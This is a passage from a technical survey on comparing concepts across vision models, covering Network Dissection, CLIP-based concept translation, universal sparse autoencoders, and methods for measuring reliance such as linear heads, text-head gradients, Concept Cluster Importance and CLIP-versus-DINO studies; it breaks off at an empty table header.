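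Work on language models instead uses *crosscoders*, sparse autoencoders that learn one dictionary for two models at once. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the standard training objective favours shared concepts over concepts exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also finds that this objective overestimates what the models share when their activations differ substantially. Separate dictionaries can underestimate it, as with the dog's ears and snout, where the two lists differ on information that both models contain.

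## Describing several models with one set of concepts

Matching concepts between every pair of models becomes laborious with many models, since ten models form 45 pairs. With a common vocabulary, a researcher can describe each model once and then compare the descriptions. The vocabulary may consist of labelled image regions, phrases, or a dictionary trained on several models together. The choice of vocabulary affects which concepts are easy to find and can affect how similar the models appear.

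### Naming single units

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels the units (channels) of a convolutional layer with concepts by comparing where each unit responds in an image with where people have marked a concept. The labelled images come from the Broden dataset and cover more than 1,000 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

1. Record the unit's response at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the responses exceed.
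2. Enlarge each response map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels M with the labelled pixels L over all images, using the intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.
4. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, give the unit that concept's name.

The number of different concepts that a layer's units detect then serves as a score for comparing networks.

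The threshold in the fourth step is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 500 pixels and lamps cover 2,000. If 97 of the marked pixels lie on lamps, the IoU is 97/2,403, or just over 0.04. The unit then counts as a lamp detector even though about four-fifths of its marked pixels lie elsewhere. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

The score depends on how concepts line up with units, which is a more serious problem for comparing models. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Concepts therefore line up with AlexNet's units far more often than with random directions. But the later layers can undo the rotation and compute exactly the same outputs, so two networks that encode the same information could have very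 different scores.

Ordinary design choices can also change the score. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, AlexNet had far fewer detectors but nearly the same accuracy (50.5% instead of 50.0%). A variant with three times as many units in that layer had many more detectors than the original and about the same accuracy.

In some modern encoders, searching single units for concepts may work poorly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) measures how well single features of DINOv2 capture broad categories. None of the 61,440 original units scored above 0.75, while 593 of 491,520 sparse autoencoder features did. If the original units had passed at the same rate, about 74 would have scored above 0.75. Counting only the units that passed would therefore have missed concepts that other directions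 in DINOv2 represent.

### Thirteen self-supervised networks in one space

In *Inter-model Interpretability*, Mustapha, Khreich and Masri (2022) used a later version of Network Dissection, in which a segmentation network instead of people marks the concepts. They examined 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s by their own count (their list has 14 names), a supervised ResNet-50, and one with random weights.

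A network's dissection profile lists how many of the 2,048 units in its final layer matched each of the 144 concepts found in at least one network. Each count was divided by the number of concepts in its category. PCA then reduced the profiles to three dimensions, which kept 88% of the variance, and k-means found three groups of networks.

| Group | Typical profile | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fewer units for materials and objects | SwAV, DeepClusterV2, SeLaV2, BYOL, the supervised network |
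| B | Many units for materials, such as fur | InsDis, PIRL, MoCoV1 |
| C | Many units for objects | MoCoV2, PCLV1, SeLaV1 |

The training methods in group A bring related images together without pushing others apart. Most of the methods in groups B and C are contrastive, so they also push different photographs apart.

Supervised and self-supervised networks differ mainly in how many units match each concept, and much less in which concepts appear. The supervised network and BYOL, which is self-supervised, each had about 90 concepts, but more than 800 units matched them in the supervised network and fewer than 700 in BYOL. Bau and colleagues found a clearer divide in 2017, with self-supervised AlexNets having many texture detectors but few object detectors. Those networks were trained on older tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles or colouring grey photographs.

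Mustapha and colleagues suggest that a network with many "car" units may have separate detectors for wheels, mirrors and smooth edges, all of which overlap with cars. They did not test this by altering the images. Their results for two other kinds of network also show that a profile can be misleading. The random network had a few concepts, such as sky and floor, because its units responded in regions that are common in photographs. The two SimCLR networks had even fewer, although they perform very well on other tasks. SimCLR may encode many concepts along directions that don't line up with single units.

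Mustapha and colleagues averaged the predictions of pairs of networks on three datasets to test whether networks with more distant profiles make different mistakes and so gain more from being combined. Distant pairs did not reliably gain more, so distance in this space is weak evidence that two networks have complementary information.

### Borrowing CLIP's words

Phrases offer a larger vocabulary than labelled regions, but only models such as CLIP can compare them with images directly. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, extend this ability to other models by translating their features into CLIP's space. If a is a model's activation for an image and c is CLIP's vector for the same image, they choose a matrix W and a constant vector b that minimise the average of

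‖Wa + b − c‖²

over ImageNet's training images. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "in a tree" into a vector t, and the cosine similarity between t and Wa + b measures how well the phrase fits the image.

The same map gives a concept vector in the model's own activation space. Without the scaling used in cosine similarity, the score is

t · (Wa + b) = (Wᵀt) · a + t · b

so Wᵀt acts as a CAV that needs no concept images. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, a shorter workshop paper, also describe a map from CLIP to the model, which turns a phrase into a CAV directly. They found this less effective.

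The linear map works well for many pairs of models, often explaining more than 60% of the variance in the target model's activations. Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether models trained only on ImageNet could classify images when the models' translated features were compared with class names. Self-supervised vision transformers were 85% accurate at sorting images into 17 broad animal groups, compared with about 6% for guessing. Most models could barely recognise digits, and CLIP also did poorly on them, but most recognised textures and shapes much better than chance.

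Most of the models beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had only 11 images, one plain patch for each colour, so each image changes accuracy by nine percentage points. On photographs with labels for 28 attributes, a ResNet-50 with translated features had an average AUC of 0.80. It was best at recognising parts of objects and worst at colours.

### Does the difference belong to the model or the map?

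When "water" works for model A but not for model B, model B may lack the concept, or model B's map may have translated the concept poorly. The translation can be poor even if the map's overall R² is high. If water accounts for 1% of the variance in CLIP's activations, a map could miss it completely and still have an R² of 0.99.

A map can also make a model seem to encode a concept that it doesn't. Suppose a model recognises koalas but has no feature for trees. Since koalas usually sit in trees, the map can learn to predict CLIP's tree information from the koala feature. Moayeri and colleagues' examples provide some evidence that this didn't happen with a DINO ResNet. Within a class, the images that scored lowest for "in a tree" didn't show the animal in a tree, which a feature for the class alone couldn't explain. These were selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

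How a researcher trains the map can also affect a comparison. Moayeri and colleagues tried training it to classify ImageNet images instead of predicting CLIP's image vectors, using CLIP's text vectors for the class names as a fixed head. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers.

| Test images | ResNets | Vision transformers |
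|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | +1.5 | +8.5 |
| Not related to ImageNet | −14.7 | −7.7 |

In both rows, the transformers improve by about seven points relative to the ResNets, even though all four encoders stay the same. A seven-point gap between the architectures could therefore come entirely from the map. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the transformers' activations have too few dimensions to predict CLIP's vectors well. If so, the architectures differ in the format of their activations but may still encode the same concepts.

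To test the map on the concept itself, a researcher can measure how well each model's translated activations predict CLIP's own similarity scores for "water" on held-out images, then train a linear probe for water on each model's original activations. If the probe works equally well in both models but the phrase doesn't, the likely cause is the map or CLIP's text vector. Even when the phrase works in both models, the vocabulary is limited to concepts that CLIP represents and someone thinks to name.

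### One sparse code for three models

A joint dictionary needs neither labels nor phrases. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one with 6,144 concepts on DINOv2, a supervised ViT, and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from images paired with text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so concept 20 has a different direction in each model but the same position in the shared code.

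Each training step begins with one model, chosen at random. Its encoder turns its patch activations into a sparse code Z, and all three decoders use this code to reconstruct their own model's activations for the same patches. If A⁽ʲ⁾ contains model j's activations and D⁽ʲ⁾ its concept directions, the loss is

L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

summed over the three models. The step then updates the chosen model's encoder and decoder. A code from DINOv2, for example, must also help to reconstruct what SigLIP and the ViT compute for the same images.

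The shared dictionary explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the ViT's. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each model explained about 80% for DINOv2 and about 70% for each of the others. Codes from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others, so the models share at least some of the information in the code.

#### Firing entropy and co-firing

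Thasarathan and colleagues say that a concept fires on a patch when its coefficient exceeds a threshold. If pᵢ is the share of a concept's firings that come from model i, its firing entropy for M models is

FE = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With three models, a concept that fires 300 times in each has an entropy of 1. If it fires 450 times in two models and never in the third, the entropy is 0.63, and if it fires in only one model, the entropy is 0. The measured entropies peaked at about 1 and 0.6. More than 1,000 concepts were at the peak near 1, and few had an entropy below 0.2.

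A concept can have an entropy of 1 even if the models don't recognise the same thing, because it could fire 300 times in each model on completely different patches. The co-fire proportion measures this overlap as the number of patches on which the concept fires in all three models, divided by the number on which it fires in model i. If the concept fires on 300 patches in each model, and on 60 of those in all three, its co-fire proportion is 0.2.

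Thasarathan and colleagues ranked concepts by energy, a measure of how much each contributes to the reconstruction. Roughly the top 100 fired together 50 to 80% of the time. The overall co-firing proportion was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. They take this as a sign that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts. But co-firing counts only patches where all three models fire, so it can't show what two of them share. For any single concept, a lower proportion in DINOv2 means only that the concept fires on more patches there than in the other models.

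A concept's energy and its number of co-firings had a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among concepts with at least 1,000 co-firings. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. Some of the correlation probably results from how the two quantities are defined, because a concept that fires often has a higher average coefficient, which raises its energy, and more chances to co-fire.

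### Concepts that fire mainly for DINOv2

Low-entropy concepts may show what distinguishes one model from the others. Several concepts that fired only for DINOv2 concern perspective and geometry. Two responded to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and two to scenes tilted or viewed at an angle, one to the left and one to the right. Others responded to sloping ground, the top faces of boxes and the brims of domed objects.

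Thasarathan and colleagues link these concepts to DINOv2's training, which requires the model to match different crops of an image and predict hidden patches. SigLIP's low-entropy concepts also fit its training. One responded to both star shapes and the word "star", and another to musical instruments and written notes.

These names are interpretations of the images and heat maps for a few selected concepts. The evidence that only DINOv2 has these concepts is also indirect. A linear probe for converging lines could show whether the other two models encode them. Changing the viewpoint while keeping the objects the same could rule out a feature that responds to roads or corridors instead.

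### Why joint training makes models look alike

Joint training favours concepts that help reconstruct the activations of several models. Suppose there is room for one more concept in the code. A perspective concept would reduce DINOv2's reconstruction error by 5 but wouldn't help the other two models, while a fur concept would reduce the error by 2 in each of the three models. A separate autoencoder for DINOv2 would gain more from perspective, but the universal one would gain more from fur, because its total error would fall by 6 instead of 5.

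Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this preference for shared concepts. Because of it, the proportion of universal concepts in the dictionary can't be used to estimate how much the models have in common. The dictionary can still support the narrower claim that a particular concept responds to the same patches in all three models.

The researchers compared the universal dictionary's directions with those from an autoencoder trained on each model alone. For the ViT, 38% of concepts had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. No random vectors passed this threshold. Concepts that often fired together were more likely to have a match. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But sparse autoencoders can also change considerably between seeds, so a fairer baseline would be the overlap between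 two separate autoencoders trained on the same model.

Sharing an index doesn't guarantee that two models share a concept either. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) distinguishes translation, where one model's code can reconstruct another's activations, from concept consistency, where both models give the same input the same code. Universal sparse autoencoders are trained for translation. Suppose that in both decoders the direction for "wheel on road" is the sum of the directions for "wheel" and "road". Model A could use the combined concept and model B the two separate ones. Each model's code would then reconstruct the other's activations perfectly, but no concept would fire in both models. In the paper's experiments, training for either property didn't reliably produce the other.

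Dhimoila and colleagues also provide some evidence that joint training needn't erase differences between models. In a synthetic test with known shared and private factors, adding a translation objective recovered the shared factors without removing the private ones. Whether this holds for real vision models will depend partly on how many concepts the dictionary can hold.

Another solution is to give each model a private dictionary alongside a shared one. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that universal sparse autoencoders give a concept the same index in every model but leave each model with its own direction for it. Their method projects all activations to the same number of dimensions, so that all models can use the same shared directions. A learned gate then divides the concepts between the shared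 and private dictionaries.

For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the average R² was 0.54 with the shared dictionary alone, 0.11 with the private dictionaries alone and 0.60 with both. These figures don't show that the models' representations are mostly the same, because the loss includes a term that trains the shared dictionary to reconstruct everything by itself, which discourages reliance on the private dictionaries. A large shared dictionary could also contain directions that only one model uses. Zhu and Luo add another term that encourages the models to activate the same concepts, so training also partly determines how often they do.

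### From a shared vocabulary to reliance

None of these methods needs a model's classification head, so they show which concepts the models encode but not which ones the models use. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that Network Dissection doesn't show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. To find out, a researcher can set the unit to zero and measure the change in the class logit. For a text concept, the derivative of the logit along Wᵀt measures how sensitive the logit is to the concept.

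With a joint dictionary, the researcher needs to trace each concept through its own model's head to find how much it matters for a class, because the concept's energy doesn't measure this. Suppose one concept adds (6, 2) to the activation on average and another adds (0, 3). Their energies, the squared lengths of these vectors, are 40 and 9. If the head's weights for a class are (0, 1), the concepts contribute 2 and 3 to the logit, so the second concept matters more for that class despite its much lower energy.

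The researcher also needs to check that the head can use the activations the dictionary was trained on. Thasarathan and colleagues removed the class tokens and trained their dictionary on final-layer patch tokens, which can't affect the logit if the head uses only the class token. For such a model, testing reliance would require concepts from an earlier block or from the class token. Testing DINOv2 would also require adding a head.

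## Measuring reliance in encoders that have no class output

Researchers must add a head to an encoder such as DINO before they can measure how sensitive the encoder is to a concept or how much it depends on one, so the result describes the encoder and the head together. They can train a linear classifier on the frozen features, fine-tune the whole network or, with CLIP, use text prompts as the head.

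### A linear classifier on frozen features

The researcher keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the weights w and the constant b in the logit w · z + b, where z is the encoder's output. As with any linear head, a single CAV v scores 0 or 1, depending on the sign of w · v. v depends on the encoder and the probe images, while w depends on how the researcher trained the head.

This matters most when two concepts are redundant. Suppose an encoder has one feature for webbed feet, with values of 1 or −1, and one for water, with values of 2 or −2. In the training images, both are positive for every waterbird and negative for every landbird. A head that gives waterbirds a logit of 2 and landbirds −2 can use any weights w₁ for webbed feet and w₂ for water that satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Which of these weights it learns depends on the regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

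| Penalty | Weights | Feet add | Water adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| L2, after scaling both features to the same range | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All three heads give the same logits on the training images. For a waterbird on land, the logits are −1.2, −2 and 0, so the first two heads classify it as a landbird and the third favors neither class. If another encoder had the larger values for feet, the L1 head would rely only on feet instead of only on water, even though both encoders represent both cues perfectly.

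The head's training data can matter even more. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer language-supervised model, on Waterbirds, with heads trained on data in which 95% or 100% of the birds had the usual background. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy over five runs, on test images split evenly between the four groups.

| Head | CLIP, average / worst | SigLIP 2, average / worst |
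|---|---|---|
| Text prompts only | 74.5% / 51.3% | 72.4% / 50.9% |
| Linear, 95% | 79.8% / 61.6% | 83.6% / 67.4% |
| Linear, 100% | 62.4% / 24.5% | 63.2% / 21.9% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 93.4% / 91.3% | 94.6% / 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 95% | 88.8% / 72.6% | 86.9% / 70.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 100% | 61.7% / 23.8% | 59.2% / 19.4% |

Removing the exceptions, which made up 5% of the head's training data, lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 24.5%, although the encoder stayed the same. How much CLIP relies on backgrounds in this task therefore depends on the head.

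The encoder still limits what a new head can do. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on pictures whose textures had been replaced. On images whose shape and texture suggested different classes, the share the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on the altered pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the same method on medical data and found the retrained classifiers still susceptible to spurious correlations.

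### Fine-tuning changes the encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights as well as the head's, so the researcher has to refit every CAV and ends up comparing the tuned models rather than the original encoders. For example, Kondapaneni and colleagues found a similarity between DINO and MAE encoders that had already been fine-tuned on the same bird labels.

Fine-tuning can even reverse the ranking of two encoders. With linear heads trained on the 95% data, SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy was 5.8 points higher than CLIP's, but after fine-tuning on the same data it was 2.3 points lower. The standard deviations between runs were at most 1.6 points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

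*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models that used text prompts with 44 that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The prompted models tended to classify by shape, and fine-tuning weakened this tendency. The fine-tuned models handled unusual patterns and partly visible objects better, but unusual textures and large objects worse. Fine-tuning replaces the head as well as altering the encoder, so some of these changes may come from the new head.

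### The gradient of a text head

In zero-shot classification, CLIP's score for a class is the cosine similarity between the image embedding z and the text embedding t of a prompt such as "a photo of a duck". If t has length one, the score is

s(z) = (z · t) / |z|

By the quotient rule, its gradient with respect to z is t/|z| − (z · t)z/|z|³. Writing ẑ for z scaled to length one, this becomes

∇s(z) = (t − (ẑ · t)ẑ) / |z|

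The gradient is therefore the part of t perpendicular to the image embedding, divided by the embedding's length. CLIP multiplies all similarities by the same positive constant before computing probabilities, which doesn't change the gradient's direction.

Take z = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8), where the first number represents the duck and the second represents water. Then ẑ · t = 0.6, and the gradient is

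(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

The sensitivity is 0.8 along the water direction (0, 1) and 0 along the duck direction (1, 0). Yet the duck accounts for the entire similarity of 0.6, since the image contains no water. The duck sensitivity is 0 because a step along (1, 0) only lengthens the embedding, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. A sensitivity of zero under a text head is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores a concept.

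Unlike a linear head's gradient, this one changes from image to image, even at the last layer.

| Image embedding | Similarity to t | Sensitivity to water |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | −0.10 |

Adding water to an image raises the similarity until the image contains proportionally more water than the prompt vector does, and lowers it after that. The TCAV score for water over these three images is 2/3. For a linear head trained on a different encoder, the score would be 0 or 1, so the two scores aren't comparable.

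The predicted class also depends on the other prompts. If "a photo of a goose" has the text vector (0.28, 0.96), the goose score's sensitivity to water at z = (1, 0) is 0.96. Adding a little water to the embedding then raises the goose score more than the duck score, which makes "duck" less likely. Comparisons of zero-shot classifiers should therefore use the difference between two classes' scores.

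### Rewording the prompt

Changing the prompt changes t, and therefore the gradient, even though the encoder stays the same. If "a close-up of a duck" has the text vector (0.96, 0.28), the sensitivity to water at z = (1, 0) falls from 0.8 to 0.28.

*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested how prompt wording affects accuracy by turning ImageNet photographs upside down and adding "upside-down" to the prompt for every class. Accuracy rose from 51.17% to 52.48%, but also rose to 52.19% with the false description "upright" and to 52.02% with a random string. Over 13 kinds of altered image, the average gain was 1.16 points with a correct description, 0.57 with a wrong one and 0.64 with random text, so about half of the gain came from adding any text at all.

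An and colleagues also drew heat maps for photographs, including ones of a leopard and a waterbird. When the prompt named the true background, the maps highlighted the animal more and the background less. These are selected examples, but they show that a small change in wording can alter which evidence a zero-shot classifier appears to use.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that instructing vision-language models to identify either the shape or the texture shifts their answers on images where the two conflict. However, it concludes that language alone doesn't fundamentally change how much the models rely on the underlying cue.

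CLIP's developers reduced the influence of any single wording by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates, such as "a bad photo of a duck". The average still depends on which templates they chose, so a study of zero-shot reliance should report how much its results vary across several reasonable sets of prompts.

### Concept Cluster Importance

A text head's gradient can be zero even for the concept that produces the whole similarity, so removing parts of the image measures reliance more directly. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduced Concept Cluster Importance (CCI) for this purpose. CCI needs no training and works on one image at a time.

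1. Run the image through CLIP's vision transformer and group the patch embeddings with k-means. The published examples use seven groups.
2. For each group, set the attention scores for its patches to minus infinity in every layer. Attention then gives these patches zero weight, so the class token can't draw information from them.
3. Compute the new similarity to the text, s_k, and the drop, Δs_k = s − s_k.
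4. Divide each drop by the sum of all the drops, and colour each group's patches by the result to make a heat map.

If the similarity is 0.30 and falls to 0.24 without the duck and to 0.27 without the water, the drops are 0.06 and 0.03. If these are the only drops, the duck's weight is 2/3 and the water's is 1/3. Drops of 0.006 and 0.003 would give the same weights, so we can't tell from the weights which of two models depends more on water. The weights are also hard to interpret if hiding a region raises the similarity. For example, drops of 0.06 and −0.04 give weights of 3 and −2.

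CCI is close to a test of dependence, but it hides patches inside the network instead of editing the photograph. This avoids the black squares that skewed the ResNet's predictions in Jain and colleagues' experiments. The groups are unnamed and aren't matched across images, so CCI doesn't measure a concept such as "water" across a class without a further labelling step.

To check the heat maps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the most important pixels with noise and recorded how fast ImageNet accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.181 for CCI and 0.246 for the best earlier method.

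#### Sorting CLIP's mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues then used CCI to classify errors. They separate the object from the background with a segmentation model, and count an error as background-driven if the heat map for the wrong answer overlaps mainly with the background. When the map falls on the object, they use GPT-4o to assess whether the predicted and true classes look alike, such as chimpanzee and siamang.

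They applied this to CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs divided into backgrounds that are easy or hard for CLIP. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but backgrounds drove a similar share of those errors, 6.23% and 7.26%. They conclude that a fall in accuracy is a poor measure of background reliance. Most errors were indeed confusions between similar animals, but background-driven errors rose from 2.0% to 3.4% of all images, so the hard backgrounds did cause more errors of this kind.

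#### COVAR and 18 CLIP variants

CounterAnimals doesn't control the animal's pose or size, so Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. They then made 11 variants of each of these 33,000 images, which brought the total to 396,000: four at new scales, two from new viewpoints, two flipped, one rotated, one shifted and one cropped.

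They tested 18 variants of CLIP and the related model SigLIP on all 1,000 ImageNet class names. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of errors driven by the background. The last row is the mean of the published values for all 18 models.

| Model and training data | New background | New viewpoint | New scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% / 14.0% | 21.8% / 14.5% | 22.1% / 38.2% |
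| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% / 15.6% | 26.1% / 16.8% | 25.0% / 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% / 23.6% | 28.5% / 22.9% | 24.2% / 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% / 14.2% | 27.7% / 15.7% | 27.2% / 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 62.2% / 15.7% | 30.3% / 17.1% | 32.6% / 30.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION | 61.6% / 17.8% | 34.2% / 19.6% | 33.5% / 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14, WebLI | 63.3% / 25.3% | 34.1% / 27.0% | 36.9% / 42.3% |
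| Mean of 18 models | 59.0% / 18.5% | 29.7% / 19.6% | 31.1% / 35.1% |

New viewpoints and new scales roughly halved accuracy, but only new scales greatly increased the share of errors driven by the background. Agarwal and colleagues infer that viewpoint errors reflect a general lack of robustness. However, new viewpoints produced far more errors, and background-driven errors rose from about 8% to about 14% of all images, so reliance on the background may have contributed to the viewpoint errors too.

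ViT-L/14 and SigLIP 2 SO/14 had similar accuracy on new backgrounds but clearly different shares, 15.7% and 25.3%. The evidence about what causes such differences is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that smaller patches reduce reliance on the background. The results for the two ViT-B models trained on DataComp fit this, but the OpenAI pair differs slightly in the opposite direction on new backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues also credit curated training data such as DataComp, yet a DataComp model has the highest share at new scales.

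The increase at new scales may also come partly from CCI itself. The scale variants shrink objects by up to a factor of eight, so an object that filled a 224-pixel image would be 28 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch is larger than that, so hiding the object also hides some of the background.

COVAR's error analysis also leaves out correct answers that rely on the background. In one example, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, mainly from the surrounding water.

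### A fair comparison of three kinds of encoder

To compare a supervised encoder, CLIP and DINO, a researcher can give all three the same kind of new head.

1. Choose encoders with the same architecture and size where possible, such as three ViT-B/16 models. Discard the supervised model's head and CLIP's text head.
2. Train a linear head for each encoder on the same images and labels. Scale every feature to the same spread, and choose the penalty's strength by the same rule on the same validation images.
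3. Repeat with several random samples of the training images. Changing only the head's random seed achieves little, because L2-regularised logistic regression has a single best solution.
4. Train one set of heads on data in which the concept and the class are correlated, and another on balanced data. If an encoder's head depends on water only in the first case, its features also support a classifier that doesn't need water.
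5. Report the accuracy of a probe for the concept, the size of the logit's derivative along the concept direction, and the change in the logit when someone edits the concept out of the images.

The models' original heads are still worth testing if people will use them, but those results describe each encoder and its head together. For fine-tuned models, the researcher should also use the same training schedule across models and repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds.

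This design can't control for differences in pretraining data. If the new heads classify ImageNet images, a supervised ImageNet encoder has already been trained on those labels. CLIP was instead trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. A difference between the encoders could therefore come from the pretraining data rather than the type of supervision. Often only one encoder of each kind has been released, and training more heads doesn't show whether a second pretraining run would give the same result.

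The same head also does not suit every encoder equally well. A linear head may miss a concept that an encoder represents nonlinearly, and it can ignore the background more easily if the encoder represents a scene as the sum of its object and its background.

Zaazou and Thomas tested this additivity on 300,000 composite images. They measured the cosine similarity between the whole scene's embedding and the sum of its two parts' embeddings. For ViT-B/16 encoders, the similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.73 for MAE, 0.72 for a model supervised on ImageNet and 0.66 for DINOv2.

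These values may exaggerate the differences, because some encoders give all images similar embeddings. If every pair of images had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the measure would be 0.84 even for a scene and two unrelated pictures. Computing a baseline from unrelated pictures for each encoder would show how much of the gap reflects additivity.

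## Supervised, self-supervised and language-supervised models compared

The released versions of CLIP and DINO differ in their training data and length of training as well as their training objective. CLIP went through its captioned images 32 times, processing about 12.8 billion in all, while DINO went through ImageNet 300 times, processing about 384 million. A concept that appears only in CLIP could therefore come from the captions, the wider range of images or the longer training. The same uncertainty applies to the common claim that language supervision teaches a vision model semantic concepts, such as object categories, while self-supervision teaches it colour, texture and geometry, since much of the evidence comes from these two models.

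### The same images with and without captions

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by training a CLIP model and a DINO model from scratch, using the ViT-B/16 architecture for both, for 20 passes through the same 10 million web images. Only CLIP received the captions. They then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features to test what the features encode. The table compares the accuracy of these matched models with that of the released ones.

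| Test | Released CLIP | Released DINO | Matched CLIP | Matched DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 79.5% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 80.8% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 74.9% | 71.0% | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 89.7% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |

When the models are trained on the same images, CLIP loses its lead on ImageNet and falls slightly behind on flowers. Its lead on cars stays at about 20 points, and its lead on birds grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision helps with fine distinctions, but flowers are an exception. This may be because captions name a car's model more often than a flower's species, which could be checked by counting the names in the captions.

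Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images whose embeddings were similar in one model (cosine similarity above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). Pairs that were similar only in CLIP shared an object or text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO shared colours or a visual style. This is the main evidence for the claim that CLIP captures categories and DINO responds to appearance.

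However, the two matched models encode ImageNet's categories about equally well. Both findings can be true, because similarity depends on which features are largest, while a probe can also use small ones. For example, if the first number in an embedding represents the object and the second the colour, a red car and a blue car might be (3, 1) and (3, −1) in CLIP, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and (1, 3) and (1, −3) in DINO, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. If other objects have a negative first number, a linear probe can separate cars from them perfectly in both models, even though the object is less prominent in DINO's embeddings.

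Two small tests in the paper's appendix measure this prominence. For images of different letters and digits, the average cosine similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols more. For patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO, a tiny difference. Neither test has a baseline from ordinary photographs to show how high the cosine similarity usually is in each model. The patterns test also doesn't vary colour or style, so the selected pairs are the only evidence for the claim about colour and style.

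### Answering questions about images

Researchers can also connect an encoder to a language model and ask it questions about images. A correct answer shows that the language model could extract the necessary information from the encoder's features. Because the language model can use nonlinear combinations of features, this method can detect encoded information that a linear probe could miss.

Liu and colleagues compared CLIP and DINO on 20 benchmarks, first with the language model Vicuna and then with Qwen2. Each cell shows the accuracy with CLIP, then with DINO.

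| Questions | With Vicuna | With Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2% / 46.2% | 57.9% / 54.0% |
| Reasoning | 41.2% / 41.5% | 47.7% / 47.6% |
| Documents and charts | 33.2% / 33.1% | 40.6% / 39.9% |
| Reading text in images | 47.5% / 40.0% | 51.4% / 47.6% |

With Vicuna, the only clear difference is in reading text, where CLIP leads by 7.5 points. With Qwen2, that lead falls to 3.8 points, but CLIP also leads by 3.9 points on general questions. The encoders stayed the same, so part of any gap depends on how well the language model can use their features. Liu and colleagues trained one encoder of each kind, so the results don't show how much the gaps would change with another seed.

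In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 2 billion web images. They trained CLIP on the images with their captions, and trained Web-DINO, which uses DINOv2's method, on the images alone. They also trained Web-DINO on two subsets, one containing only images with some text and the other only images with charts, tables or documents. The table gives average scores on 16 benchmarks for models with 2 billion parameters.

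| Model | Share of images used | General | Knowledge | Vision-centric | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
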